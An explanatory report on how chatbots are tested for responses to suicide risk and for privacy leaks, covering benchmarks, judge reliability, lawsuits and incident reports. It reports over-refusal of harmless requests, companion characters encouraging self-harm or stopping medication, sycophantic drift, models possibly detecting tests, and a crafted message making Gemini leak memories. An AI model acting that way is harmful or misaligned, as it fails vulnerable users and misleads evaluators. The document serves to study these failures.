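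All three chatbots declined the very-high-risk questions every time. Below that level, whether they answered directly had little relation to the clinicians' risk ratings. ChatGPT answered 78% of high-risk questions directly and 73% of low-risk ones, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). ChatGPT often declined harmless requests, such as one for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, and the helpline number it gave was out of date. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies by Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), reports that the odds of a direct answer did not differ significantly between very-low-risk questions and low-, medium- or high-risk ones.

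McBain's team tested models that are now old. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) put the same 30 questions to three versions of GPT-5. The table combines both sets of results.

| Model | Direct answers: very low risk | Direct answers: high risk | Direct answers: very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 69% | 0% |
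| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 33.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 56.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 followed the clinicians' ratings fairly well, but its successor, GPT-5.1, fell back to the 2024 level. Almost all of GPT-5.1's direct answers to very-high-risk questions were to one question, which it answered directly 81 times out of 100. The set has only five high-risk and six very-high-risk questions, so even 100 repeats of each are weak evidence of how a model would answer other questions.

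Direct answers can be useful, too. Four of the six people who wrote *Beyond Simulations* work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash. Ash gave direct answers only 11% of the time and never to a high-risk question. But it also gave direct answers to only about 5% of the very-low-risk questions, which included plain requests for statistics. A chatbot that refused every question would score even better on directness but wouldn't help a worried parent.

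McBain's team also accessed the models through cloud services for programmers rather than the public apps, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compares the two. Models directly answered 24.8% of very-high-risk prompts through the programming interfaces and 4.6% in the apps. For high-risk prompts, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%. Gemini was an exception to the overall pattern. Tests through programming interfaces can therefore exaggerate the danger to ordinary users, but the apps still gave 138 direct answers to questions that clinicians had placed in the highest-risk group.

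Some older tests no longer show differences between models. Stamatis and colleagues found that the GPT-5 models responded properly nearly 100% of the time to plainly unsafe requests and to repeated attempts to talk them out of refusing. But on a set of prompts about eating disorders, GPT-5 gave harmful answers 18% of the time and GPT-5.2 54% of the time. When the testers added a harmless-sounding purpose to each prompt, GPT-5's rate rose to 34%.

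### Researchers posing as patients

Single questions can't show how a chatbot treats someone who reveals a problem gradually, so the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and his colleagues posed as three teenagers from cases used to train health workers. One needed help with self-harm, another with drug or alcohol use, and the third after a sexual assault. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that they held 75 conversations with 25 of the most visited chatbots, which works out at one per chatbot for each case.

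General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini failed to mention a helpline or similar resource in about a quarter of conversations. Companion chatbots, which play a character, did worse on all five measures, including empathy and recognising when a person should take over. One suggested that an assaulted teenager's own actions might have attracted the attention. Another told a teenager with suicidal thoughts to go ahead and that it had no interest in their life.

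That last reply is clear encouragement, whereas leaving out a helpline is a failure to respond to a warning sign, so a single failure rate covering both would not be very informative. One conversation per case is also too few to estimate how often a chatbot would give the cruel reply, which could be half the time or once in 10,000 conversations. Brewster warned against general statements about the chatbots' quality because his team did not compare them with clinicians.

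Researchers at Brown University took real people's messages from old chatbot transcripts and sent them to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, which they had instructed to apply a common therapy technique. Licensed psychologists then found five kinds of unethical behaviour in the replies, including rejecting a person who was already lonely and agreeing too readily with a harmful belief. The users' wording is authentic, but the messages were written in earlier chats, so they don't respond to the new model's replies.

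Chatbots have also performed poorly in other tests. In one study that Elbarbary and colleagues reviewed, none of 29 commercial mental-health chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models cannot safely replace mental-health professionals because they express stigma and respond inappropriately. Models can also overreact. In another study in the review, GPT-4o recommended hospital care for every veteran in a set of written cases, regardless of urgency.

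Two American consumer groups tried much longer conversations. In *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), one researcher exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. The researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was taking an antidepressant and was unhappy with both the medicine and their psychiatrist.

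The user first wondered about stopping the medicine at the 48th message, and one therapist character asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew. Fifteen messages later, it praised the user's bravery. At the 68th message, it again urged caution and recommended a doctor's guidance, but by about the 97th it was supplying a plan for reducing the dose. About 18 messages later, the user mentioned that the psychiatrist thought the medicine was helping, and the character replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." A psychiatrist character resisted the idea of stopping for about 90 messages after the user first mentioned it, then supported it.

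Bowen Wan's parents describe a similar sequence in their lawsuit against OpenAI, but here the testers had the whole conversation and could identify the message where each change occurred. The therapist character went from caution to praise and back to caution before its safeguard failed, so a tester who looked only at the 68th message would have found the safeguard working.

Two of the five characters eventually supplied plans. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of characters that would do so could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Hengesbach and Winters describe their test as an investigation of what such a conversation can look like, and do not present the result as a rate.

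### Why long conversations are harder

Each reply depends on the earlier ones, so fifty warm, agreeable replies make another one likely. Hengesbach and Winters quote the head of Anthropic's "AI psychiatry" team giving much the same explanation, that as a conversation grows, the earlier messages outweigh the model's built-in idea of how a helpful assistant behaves. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

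In an invented, low-stakes example, a tired man asks a chatbot whether it would be awful to skip choir practice tonight. The chatbot tells him that one evening off is fine and suggests letting the conductor know. Ten messages later, he complains that nobody in the choir ever asks how he is, and the chatbot replies that this sounds hurtful and that he deserves people who notice him. After another ten messages, he is thinking of leaving the choir. The chatbot reminds him that these people don't notice him and describes leaving as choosing his own peace. When he finally mentions that a friend from the choir has rung twice and asks whether he has to ring back, the chatbot answers that he doesn't owe anyone a conversation.

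Most of these replies would pass if a judge saw them one at a time. But the chatbot treats the man's complaint on a bad evening as a fact and bases its later answers on it, even after the two phone calls, which are evidence against it. If he had opened a new chat and asked whether to return a friend's call, the chatbot would probably have said yes. Sycophancy contributes to the problem, as does the fact that nobody else was in the conversation who might have said that the choir was worried about him.

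Long conversations also contain more failures because they contain more replies. If each reply had a fixed 0.5% chance of being harmful, about 5% of conversations with ten replies would contain a harmful one, compared with about 53% of those with 150, even though the safeguard never weakened. To show that safeguards degrade, a test has to find that the rate of harmful replies rises as conversations go on.

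Testing also has to separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of pressure from the user. In the Character.AI test, the user first said "maybe I should stop" and later announced a decision, so both the message and its place in the conversation changed. Testers could send the later message on its own at the start of a new conversation, and again after a hundred messages about something harmless, such as gardening. If the answer were worse only after the long conversation about the medicine, the likely cause would be that conversation's content, but if it were equally bad after the gardening messages, the likely cause would be length.

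### A second model as the user

Few researchers have time to type hundreds of such conversations whenever a company updates its model. Spring Health, a mental-health company, has automated the work with VERA-MH, a test that focuses on suicide risk. One language model plays the user, the chatbot being tested replies, and another model judges the transcript.

In *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), the user model plays 100 invented people, or personas. Thirty each are at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and ten are at no risk. They also differ in age, isolation, recent troubles and willingness to disclose what they feel. Each persona has two conversations of up to 30 turns. In early versions, the user model wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The designers then instructed it to write as the persona would and to leave if it was getting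 nothing useful. Many simulated users now end the conversation in apparent frustration.

The judge answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes-or-no. The questions fall under five headings: whether the chatbot noticed a possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept within the limits of an AI. Under each heading, the judge checks for the most serious faults first and stops when it finds one. Each heading that applies then gets a rating of best practice, suboptimal or high potential for harm. Developers can therefore see which fault caused a bad rating, which a single score would not show.

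The May 2026 edition compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. It gives each model a grid of twenty percentages instead of an overall score, which its designers concede makes comparison harder.

The best source for failure rates checked by people is a trial of an earlier version with ten personas. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) generated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Three licensed clinicians rated each conversation under all five headings without knowing which chatbot had produced it. Of their 1,350 ratings, 30.7% were best practice, 33.6% suboptimal and 23.9% high potential for harm. These percentages are shares of ratings, not of conversations.

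Most of the serious faults were omissions. According to the model judge's ratings, in 45 of the 90 conversations the chatbot never properly established whether the user was suicidal or in danger. In 50, it seriously failed to guide the user to human help, for instance by giving no valid crisis line. In two, it shared information about possible methods. None of the judge's 98 ratings of serious harm was for glamorising suicide.

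The lawsuits describe almost the opposite pattern, in which chatbots mainly encourage harmful acts but also refer users to helplines. Part of the difference arises because the cases that reach court are not a representative sample. Conversation length may explain another part, since a chatbot that starts to romanticise death only after several weeks would look harmless in a 20-turn test.

### How good the judges are

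Clinicians can serve as a standard only if they agree with one another. Bentley and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings in 229 of 1,350 comparisons (17%). If they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, they would have differed about 72% of the time. Alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore about 1 − 0.17/0.72, or 0.76, which matches the published 0.77 apart from rounding. By convention, an alpha above 0.70 counts as reliable.

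An average like this can hide sharp disagreements. The clinicians were experienced and had a detailed rulebook, but when two of them disagreed about a reply, the most common combination of ratings was best practice from one and high potential for harm from the other. Neither a human nor an AI judge can be accurate on replies that have no accepted answer.

The model judge, GPT-4o, reached an alpha of 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view, and three other judge models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. Each model was very consistent when it judged the same conversations five times. But across the four models, the judges identified only 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' majority considered high potential for harm.

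In this trial the misses hardly affected the overall rate, because false alarms nearly offset them. GPT-4o was too lenient in 61 comparisons with individual clinicians and too severe in 53. It gave 21.8% of its ratings as high potential for harm, close to the clinicians' 23.9%. The errors balance only when harmful replies are common. GPT-4o raised false alarms in about 6% of the roughly 870 comparisons where the clinician had considered the reply acceptable. If a much better chatbot earned only one seriously bad rating in 1,000 from clinicians, a judge with the same false-alarm rate would still report about 6%. Such a judge could detect that a chatbot often gives harmful replies, but it couldn't confirm that they are rare.

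Judging whether an answer is direct is easier than judging whether it is safe. In the comparison of apps with programmers' access, a model classifier agreed with human coders about directness on 96.3% of 300 answers. Even on this easier task, agreement was lowest, at 90%, for the high-risk questions.

A judge may also favour models from its own family. GPT-4o's ratings matched the clinicians' most closely for conversations with GPT-4o (alpha 0.92) and least closely for those with Gemini 3 (0.71). But the clinicians also agreed with one another most on GPT-4o, so its replies may just be easier to rate. Bentley and colleagues recommend combining judges from several companies, which is sensible even if GPT-4o isn't biased.

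### Whether the simulations are realistic

Clinicians in the same trial rated the simulated users' presentation of their problems as mostly realistic, with a median of 4 out of 5. Their writing style got a median of 3, and the main complaint was repetition. The simulated users also tended to disclose suicidal feelings too openly. Clinicians' ratings of how open they were matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. This is a serious weakness because users who only hint at such feelings are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise. One real user of Ash, for example, had invented a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm, which a test designer would be unlikely to think of.

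It is also unclear what a realistic user would be like. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with chatbots. All the personas write in English, and they mostly reflect American life.

The conversations are also short. The published message counts suggest an average of ten to thirteen chatbot replies, while Wan's parents count more than 10,000 messages from her in one month. Every VERA-MH conversation starts without memory of earlier ones, and the test doesn't account for pop-up warnings, timers or any human who might step in. It therefore omits some things that make a consumer product more dangerous and others that make it safer, and the results don't show which matter more. Still, the test uses the same personas for every model, so it is better at ranking models than at estimating what happens to the public.

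The tester for PIRG and the Consumer Federation of America used no tricks. A discontented patient could easily write "maybe I should stop taking these meds", and a character that answers with a plan to stop has failed, even if many others would have refused. Still, both groups campaign for regulation and published the worst passages of a few conversations, so companies can object that they went looking for trouble. A test designed to provoke failures also can't show how often chatbots fail. VERA-MH's ten personas without any suicide risk partly address this by showing whether a chatbot also raises the alarm when it shouldn't.

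Developers have an incentive to report good results. OpenAI wrote the mental-health test on which ChatGPT improved sharply in 2025, trained the model and chose the AI graders. Slingshot AI and Spring Health also have commercial interests. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, by Judd, Vaz and colleagues at UL Research Institutes and Sentio University, is one of the outside evaluations. Spring Health has published the code for its test, VERA-MH, and a full run costs about $220, so outsiders can repeat it. However, a company could also train its model on the test's hundred personas, which would improve its results without making its chatbot safer for users who differ from them.

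A model might also behave better because it detects the test, as GPT-5.2's ability to recognize conventional test sets suggests. Repetitive simulated users would make the test easier to detect, and these studies would then undercount harmful replies. But a model could also treat a stilted conversation as fiction and play along, as a companion character would, which would make the measured failure rate too high. Researchers could investigate these effects by comparing how often the chatbot fails with simulated users whom clinicians rated realistic and how often it fails with those they did not.

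## Tests of whether assistants keep personal information private

Researchers also test privacy, typically by giving an assistant a file of facts about an invented person, asking it to write a letter or email on that person's behalf, and checking which facts it includes. These disclosures appear in the answer itself, unlike the leaks through share buttons and open databases. A letter with no personal facts would usually be useless, so testers need a way to decide which facts belong in each letter. Most use the theory of contextual integrity.

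### A diagnosis in a letter to a landlord

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In its usual form, the theory is that a flow of information should be judged by the norms of its setting. Five parameters describe the flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of transmission, such as confidentiality or a legal duty to report.

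Suppose a tenant tells an assistant he has multiple sclerosis and asks it to explain a scan. A month later he asks it to write to his landlord about a broken boiler, and the letter mentions the diagnosis.

| Parameter | Question about the scan | Letter about the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Tenant | Assistant, for the tenant |
| Recipient | Assistant | Landlord |
| Subject | Tenant | Tenant |
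| Type of information | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Terms of transmission | For help with a medical question | None that cover his health |

A landlord doesn't need to know a tenant's diagnosis to repair a boiler, and he might remember it when the lease comes up for renewal. If the tenant asked for a letter requesting a grab rail in the bathroom, mentioning the diagnosis to the same landlord could be appropriate because it would explain the request. If the diagnosis were that of the tenant's sister, the tenant's permission might not be enough to share it. A filter that removed all medical terms would improve the boiler letter, but it would also remove the reason for the request from the grab rail letter.

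### Ten invented lives and 49 tasks

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judgement with profiles of ten invented people. For each person, the researchers drew from prepared lists three events, such as a promotion or a spouse's infidelity, and nine areas of life, including health, money and housing. A language model then wrote facts about how each event affected each area, for an average of 147 facts per profile. The researchers also wrote 49 tasks that each involved a message to a particular recipient, such as a loan request to a bank officer. They gave the model under test the whole profile and asked it to write the message.

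GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. It did this while playing three kinds of people from Alan Westin's privacy surveys: one who guards personal information closely, one who weighs each case and one who is mostly unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if all three agreed every time. An average task had about 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones. The researchers excluded the other 56 or so, which had no agreed label.

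Each model wrote every message five times, and a second model listed the facts that each message stated in full. A fact counted as a violation if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong. Completeness was the average share of the necessary facts that the messages included.

| Model | Facts revealed inappropriately at least once | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
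| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The 69% for Qwen-3 32B is the share of facts that it leaked, which could be quite different from the share of its messages that contained a leak. GPT-5's 25% amounts to about 37 facts per person. It wrote roughly 230 messages for each person and had about 19,000 opportunities to disclose a fact inappropriately, so 37 leaks would have been enough to produce the 25% figure. There were probably more, since some facts must have leaked repeatedly.

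The measure is still useful because people use an assistant many times. GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it wrote each message five times, the figure rose to 25.1%. If it had leaked the same facts every time, the figure would have stayed at 9.6%. If every fact had been equally likely to leak in each round, it would have reached 1 − (1 − 0.096)^5, or about 40%. The actual figure is about halfway between, which suggests that some facts leak more readily than others but that chance also has a large effect. A user who finds no leaks in one draft therefore can't assume that the next will have none. However, the 37 leaked facts were spread among many recipients.

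*It Takes Two* (2026) reports a similar build-up in a small open model, which had leaked about 26% of the facts after 48 tasks, although special training kept the figure below 5%. The amount of information in memory also matters. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added more inappropriate facts to five of the profiles and kept the necessary ones unchanged, GPT-5's violations rose steadily but its completeness did not.

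### The right subject, but too much detail

Some of the disclosures were clearly irrelevant to the recipient. One message gave a landlord the date on which a nurse's licence had been suspended, and another gave an employer's benefits office the case number of a divorce. More often, the models kept to the relevant subject but included too much. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14% of those it didn't need.

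Newer models seem to have the same weakness. In *PiSAs* (2026), a test of assistants that serve several people, GPT-5.6 Sol shared irrelevant personal facts only 0.2% of the time, but it shared private details attached to relevant facts 35.7% of the time. Such a model would probably keep the tenant's diagnosis out of the boiler letter, but it might name his medication in the letter about the grab rail.

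Mireshghallah and colleagues also instructed GPT-5 to include only the "absolute minimum", which reduced violations, but its messages left out more of what the recipient needed. Instructing it to share every necessary fact had the opposite effect. The researchers call this a fundamental trade-off, but their comparison of models only partly supports that claim. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked less than Mistral-7B and was also more complete, so a better model can improve on both measures.

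### Harmless training that damages judgement

Companies often adapt a general model to a product by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning can damage a model's judgement about privacy even when the examples contain no privacy violations.

Researchers generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful answers. In one, the assistant asked permission before using emails or files from another context. In the other, it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. The researchers fine-tuned copies of six models on each set of answers and tested them on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which the model must choose the option that respects privacy. Models trained to ask permission lost less than 1.5% of their accuracy, while those trained to act without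 asking lost 70% on average, which would reduce a score of 90% to about 27%. On a second test, CIMemories, the latter lost 15% on average.

The office examples trained the model to use personal files without asking permission. Goel and colleagues consider this appropriate for a personal assistant, but the behaviour unsurprisingly carried over to other situations. Their experiments with existing datasets found smaller losses but are more relevant to consumer products. Two models fine-tuned on conversations about emotional situations lost 24% and 20% of their accuracy on PrivacyLens. Fine-tuning the same models on customer-service conversations reduced their accuracy by 17% and 19%, while school maths problems had almost no effect. A company that wanted to make a companion app warmer would very likely train it on emotional conversations.

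Ordinary safety tests wouldn't detect the damage. The same models' scores on a test using malicious requests changed by at most 2%, and their answers to common-sense questions were as good as before or better. None of the six models is newer than GPT-4.1, so later models may be less easily damaged.

### What a recipient can infer

A message can reveal a fact without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a hotel for a work trip. It asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, which can reveal that the traveller has diabetes even though the assistant never mentions it.

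The test combines ten invented people, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine requests in 950 cases. The attributes concern health, religion and money. In each case, the assistant's memory contains three records that point to one attribute. A second model plays the recipient, sees only the request and the reply, and makes three guesses about the person. The researchers sample five replies per case and count a leak if any of them reveals the attribute. To allow for lucky guesses, they subtract how often the second model names the same attribute when the memory contains no such records.

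| Model | Stated, ordinary instructions | Inferred, ordinary instructions | Stated, privacy instructions | Inferred, privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

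Instructions to protect privacy nearly eliminated direct statements in four of the five models but reduced inference much less. The share of tasks completed fell by no more than 2.3 percentage points. These tasks were easier to complete discreetly than those in CIMemories, because a reply only had to respect needs such as a vegetarian diet, whereas a CIMemories task such as a loan application requires disclosing some personal facts.

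The gap between stated and inferred leaks depends partly on how Huang and colleagues defined a stated leak. They counted diabetes as stated if the reply contained a word from a short list, such as "diabetic" or "T1D". "Insulin" was not on the list, so a reply that mentioned insulin but used none of the listed words could count only as an inference, even though most readers would see that the person had diabetes.

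It is also debatable whether every inference is a failure. A traveller who keeps medicine cold may be glad that someone arranged a fridge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant could ask whether the room has one without giving a reason. That would work for a fridge, but a request for a low-salt dinner hints at a health condition however the assistant words it.

### Clues that reveal more together

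*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemJoin, a test built from 288 invented cases in which individually harmless facts from separate sessions together reveal a secret. For example, a user might give an assistant the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a later session, a public directory shows that the code refers to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Together, these facts reveal where the user goes for counselling and when. Other models checked that the complete history gave the secret away and that no single session did.

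Six memory systems stored the sessions and supplied up to five records to a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, for an ordinary task that didn't require the secret. The model had instructions not to volunteer unnecessary private facts. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, the model disclosed the person, service, place and date in at least two of three attempts. The figure was 22.9% when the model received the full text of every session, and zero when it received none.

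With the retrieved records, the model completed only 13.5% to 20.1% of the tasks, so its disclosure rates may not apply to the much stronger models behind popular chatbots. The test is more informative about a common idea for protecting memory, checking each fact for sensitivity before storing it. That check would allow the date and the code to be stored, because neither is sensitive until the directory entry arrives.

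### Memories in unrelated answers

Stored memories can also affect answers to questions they have no bearing on. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models sets of about ten memories, each followed by a question. In 200 cases, the question concerned one part of the user's life and some of the memories concerned others. Irrelevant memories distorted the median model's answer in 53% of these cases. In another 200, the memories recorded the user's beliefs or identity, and the question called for a neutral answer. The median failure rate was 97%, mostly because the models adjusted their answers to suit the user. Memory can therefore make sycophancy worse even in a new conversation.

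These percentages are much higher than an ordinary user should expect, because the researchers used a search procedure that favoured questions on which models failed. Many of the failures are bad answers rather than breaches of privacy, since only the user reads them and he already knows the facts. They become breaches if he forwards the answer to a colleague without noticing, for example, an odd reference to his childhood.

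An assistant's replies may reveal what is in its memory in ways no reader would notice. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell from Claude Opus 4.6's routine replies whether its memory contained certain facts, such as a health condition. The score was the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, so random guessing would score zero. The classifier scored 0.319, while a model that only read the replies for stated or implied facts scored 0.058. The difference presumably came from patterns in wording, length and layout that vary with what the assistant has in memory.

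This is a remote danger for most people. With the same number of false alarms, the classifier detected 14.0% of the facts, while the model that read the text detected 8.2%. Anyone using the method would also have to study the same chatbot beforehand with many made-up memories. A landlord with one letter couldn't do that, but a company that receives thousands of messages written by the same assistant might be able to.

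### Other people's phone numbers

Chatbots can also disclose information about people who have never used them. At first, researchers worried mainly about memorised training text. OKDIARIO's *Fallo de seguridad inaudito de ChatGPT y Gemini*, a Spanish news report, says that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's early model GPT-2 to reproduce passages from its training data, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Today's chatbots can also search the web, so a phone number may come from a page the chatbot has just read. The model may also have made up a number that happens to belong to someone. Removing a web page can keep a number out of later searches, but it won't erase what a model has memorised or stop it from making up a number that belongs to a real person.

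Eileen Guo reported several cases in MIT Technology Review in May 2026. According to OKDIARIO's summary of them, a stranger wrote to Daniel Abraham, a software engineer in Israel, for help with the payment app PayBox because Gemini had given out his personal number as the app's customer service contact, though he didn't work there. Gemini also gave Meira Gilbert, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, the mobile number of a colleague, Yael Eiger, while Gilbert was testing it. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), a notice about Guo's article, says both women are studying how people can use chatbots to find information about individuals.

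Tech Times' *AI Chatbots Can Leak Your Personal Contact Including Phone Numbers, Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a comparison of chatbots published at about the same time. In it, ChatGPT gave an outdated phone number and address from a government document. Grok refused repeated requests, Claude cited privacy concerns and Perplexity blocked the request. Gemini declined to give private numbers but repeated contact details that a journalist had already made public. Tech Times credits the comparison to MIT Technology Review, but it probably comes from Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), whose reporter asked for the reporter's own details. A test using one person's details is a poor basis for ranking chatbots. Gemini, for example, did fairly well in this one but had given out both Abraham's and Eiger's numbers.

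In November, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who had received at least eight calls or messages in three months from people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses. Such mistakes are discovered because confused customers contact the wrong person. But if a chatbot gives someone's correct address to a harasser, the victim may never learn how the harasser got it. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent wrong numbers, which are usually less dangerous.

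### Who decides what is appropriate

Gizmodo points out that American phone books once listed nearly everyone's number and address, and people considered this normal. Many would now object to a chatbot that supplied the same details. Contextual integrity bases its standard on the norms of a time and place, so it can't settle a dispute between people who hold different norms.

The benchmarks mostly use language models to decide which disclosures count as violations. For *InferPriv*, three models judged whether each of 66 needs mattered to each of ten tasks. They agreed on 94.5% of the 660 pairs, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among people, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Mireshghallah and colleagues defend their use of GPT-5 as a labeller by citing earlier findings that models usually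 label information much as people do, or more cautiously. But an overcautious labeller would count some disclosures as violations even though most users would accept them. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and being scored against its own labels may have helped it achieve the second-lowest violation rate.

Keeping only unanimous labels makes the remaining violations hard to excuse. It also leaves out more than a third of each person's facts, including those where a user most needs good judgement. A woman who asks her manager for a week off after a miscarriage may want the email to give the reason, or she may want nobody at work to know. Both wishes are ordinary, so the assistant can't infer hers from a general norm and would have to ask.

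Asking the user for permission works less well when the information is about someone else. A user can decide to tell his employer about his own depression, but he can't give permission for his brother, who never spoke to the assistant. The company's default settings also affect how much stays private. It may prefer to store more than users expect, since a better memory makes the product more personal.

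### Whether invented profiles predict real disclosures

The people in CIMemories have unusually eventful lives, and the assistant's memory contains 147 facts about each of them. Real memories contain a smaller share of personal information. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites an earlier study in which only 28% of ChatGPT's memory entries contained any, so a real assistant would have less to leak. Real users can also read a draft and delete a sentence before sending it, unless the assistant sends the email itself.

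CIMemories could also underestimate how much personal information assistants reveal. It counts a fact only if the message states it in full, so it would miss an indirect clue such as the fridge for medical supplies. It tests only single messages, while a real recipient may write back and ask for more. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the public version of the dataset because many labels are missing, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

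Jarin and colleagues came closer to everyday use by testing the products themselves. In June and July 2026, they opened accounts for two invented people on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. Over about 3,800 sessions, they mentioned personal facts in ordinary conversations and later asked about them. The facts were unusual enough that a correct answer almost certainly came from memory.

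On average, the memories users could view contained about 20% less personal information than the products had stored. Pasting in text that contained a word such as "remember" made some products store more. Copilot stored 25% more and Claude 15% more. After the researchers deleted all memories and chats, the products revealed far less, but all five still disclosed some personal information. The facts they disclosed included some about health and self-harm.

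Gemini disclosed stored facts to an outside email recipient at a rate of 31.9%, the study's most striking figure, but this result is harder to apply to ordinary users. The researchers present it as proof that such leaks are possible, and the set-up appears to have included a message designed to cause them. The study also used only two invented people, who can't represent the public regardless of how many sessions they have.

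Researchers could get better evidence by comparing an assistant's drafts with the emails volunteers actually sent. If a volunteer deleted a sentence because its contents were none of the recipient's business, the researchers could count that sentence as a violation of the volunteer's own norms, without relying on GPT-5 to infer them.

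## Conversation records, incident collections and surveys

Chatbot companies can learn how people use their products from records of real conversations, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published estimates based on theirs. Outside researchers use the sources they can get, such as donated chat logs, doctors' notes, news reports, forum posts and questionnaires. Most of the resulting counts are not failure rates, though people often quote them as such.

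### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates what share of users show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, which allows a rough estimate of the number of people affected.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
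|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicidal planning, 0.15% of 800 million users is 1.2 million people. The user figure covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total, because many of the same people probably appear week after week.

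OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them considerably. False alarms can inflate a figure this small, as they can with model judges. If 0.05% of users were planning suicide, a detector that caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users would put the share at about 0.145%. The published figure could also be too low, because the detector may miss people who use euphemisms.

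Even a perfect detector would count users in crisis, not chatbot failures. Users may be suicidal for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and many of the 1.2 million may have received the answer a clinician would have wanted. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing the share of these conversations in which ChatGPT answered badly, but OpenAI gives only the change in that share. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply, 42,000 replies a week would still be unsatisfactory in the first case and 420 in the second.

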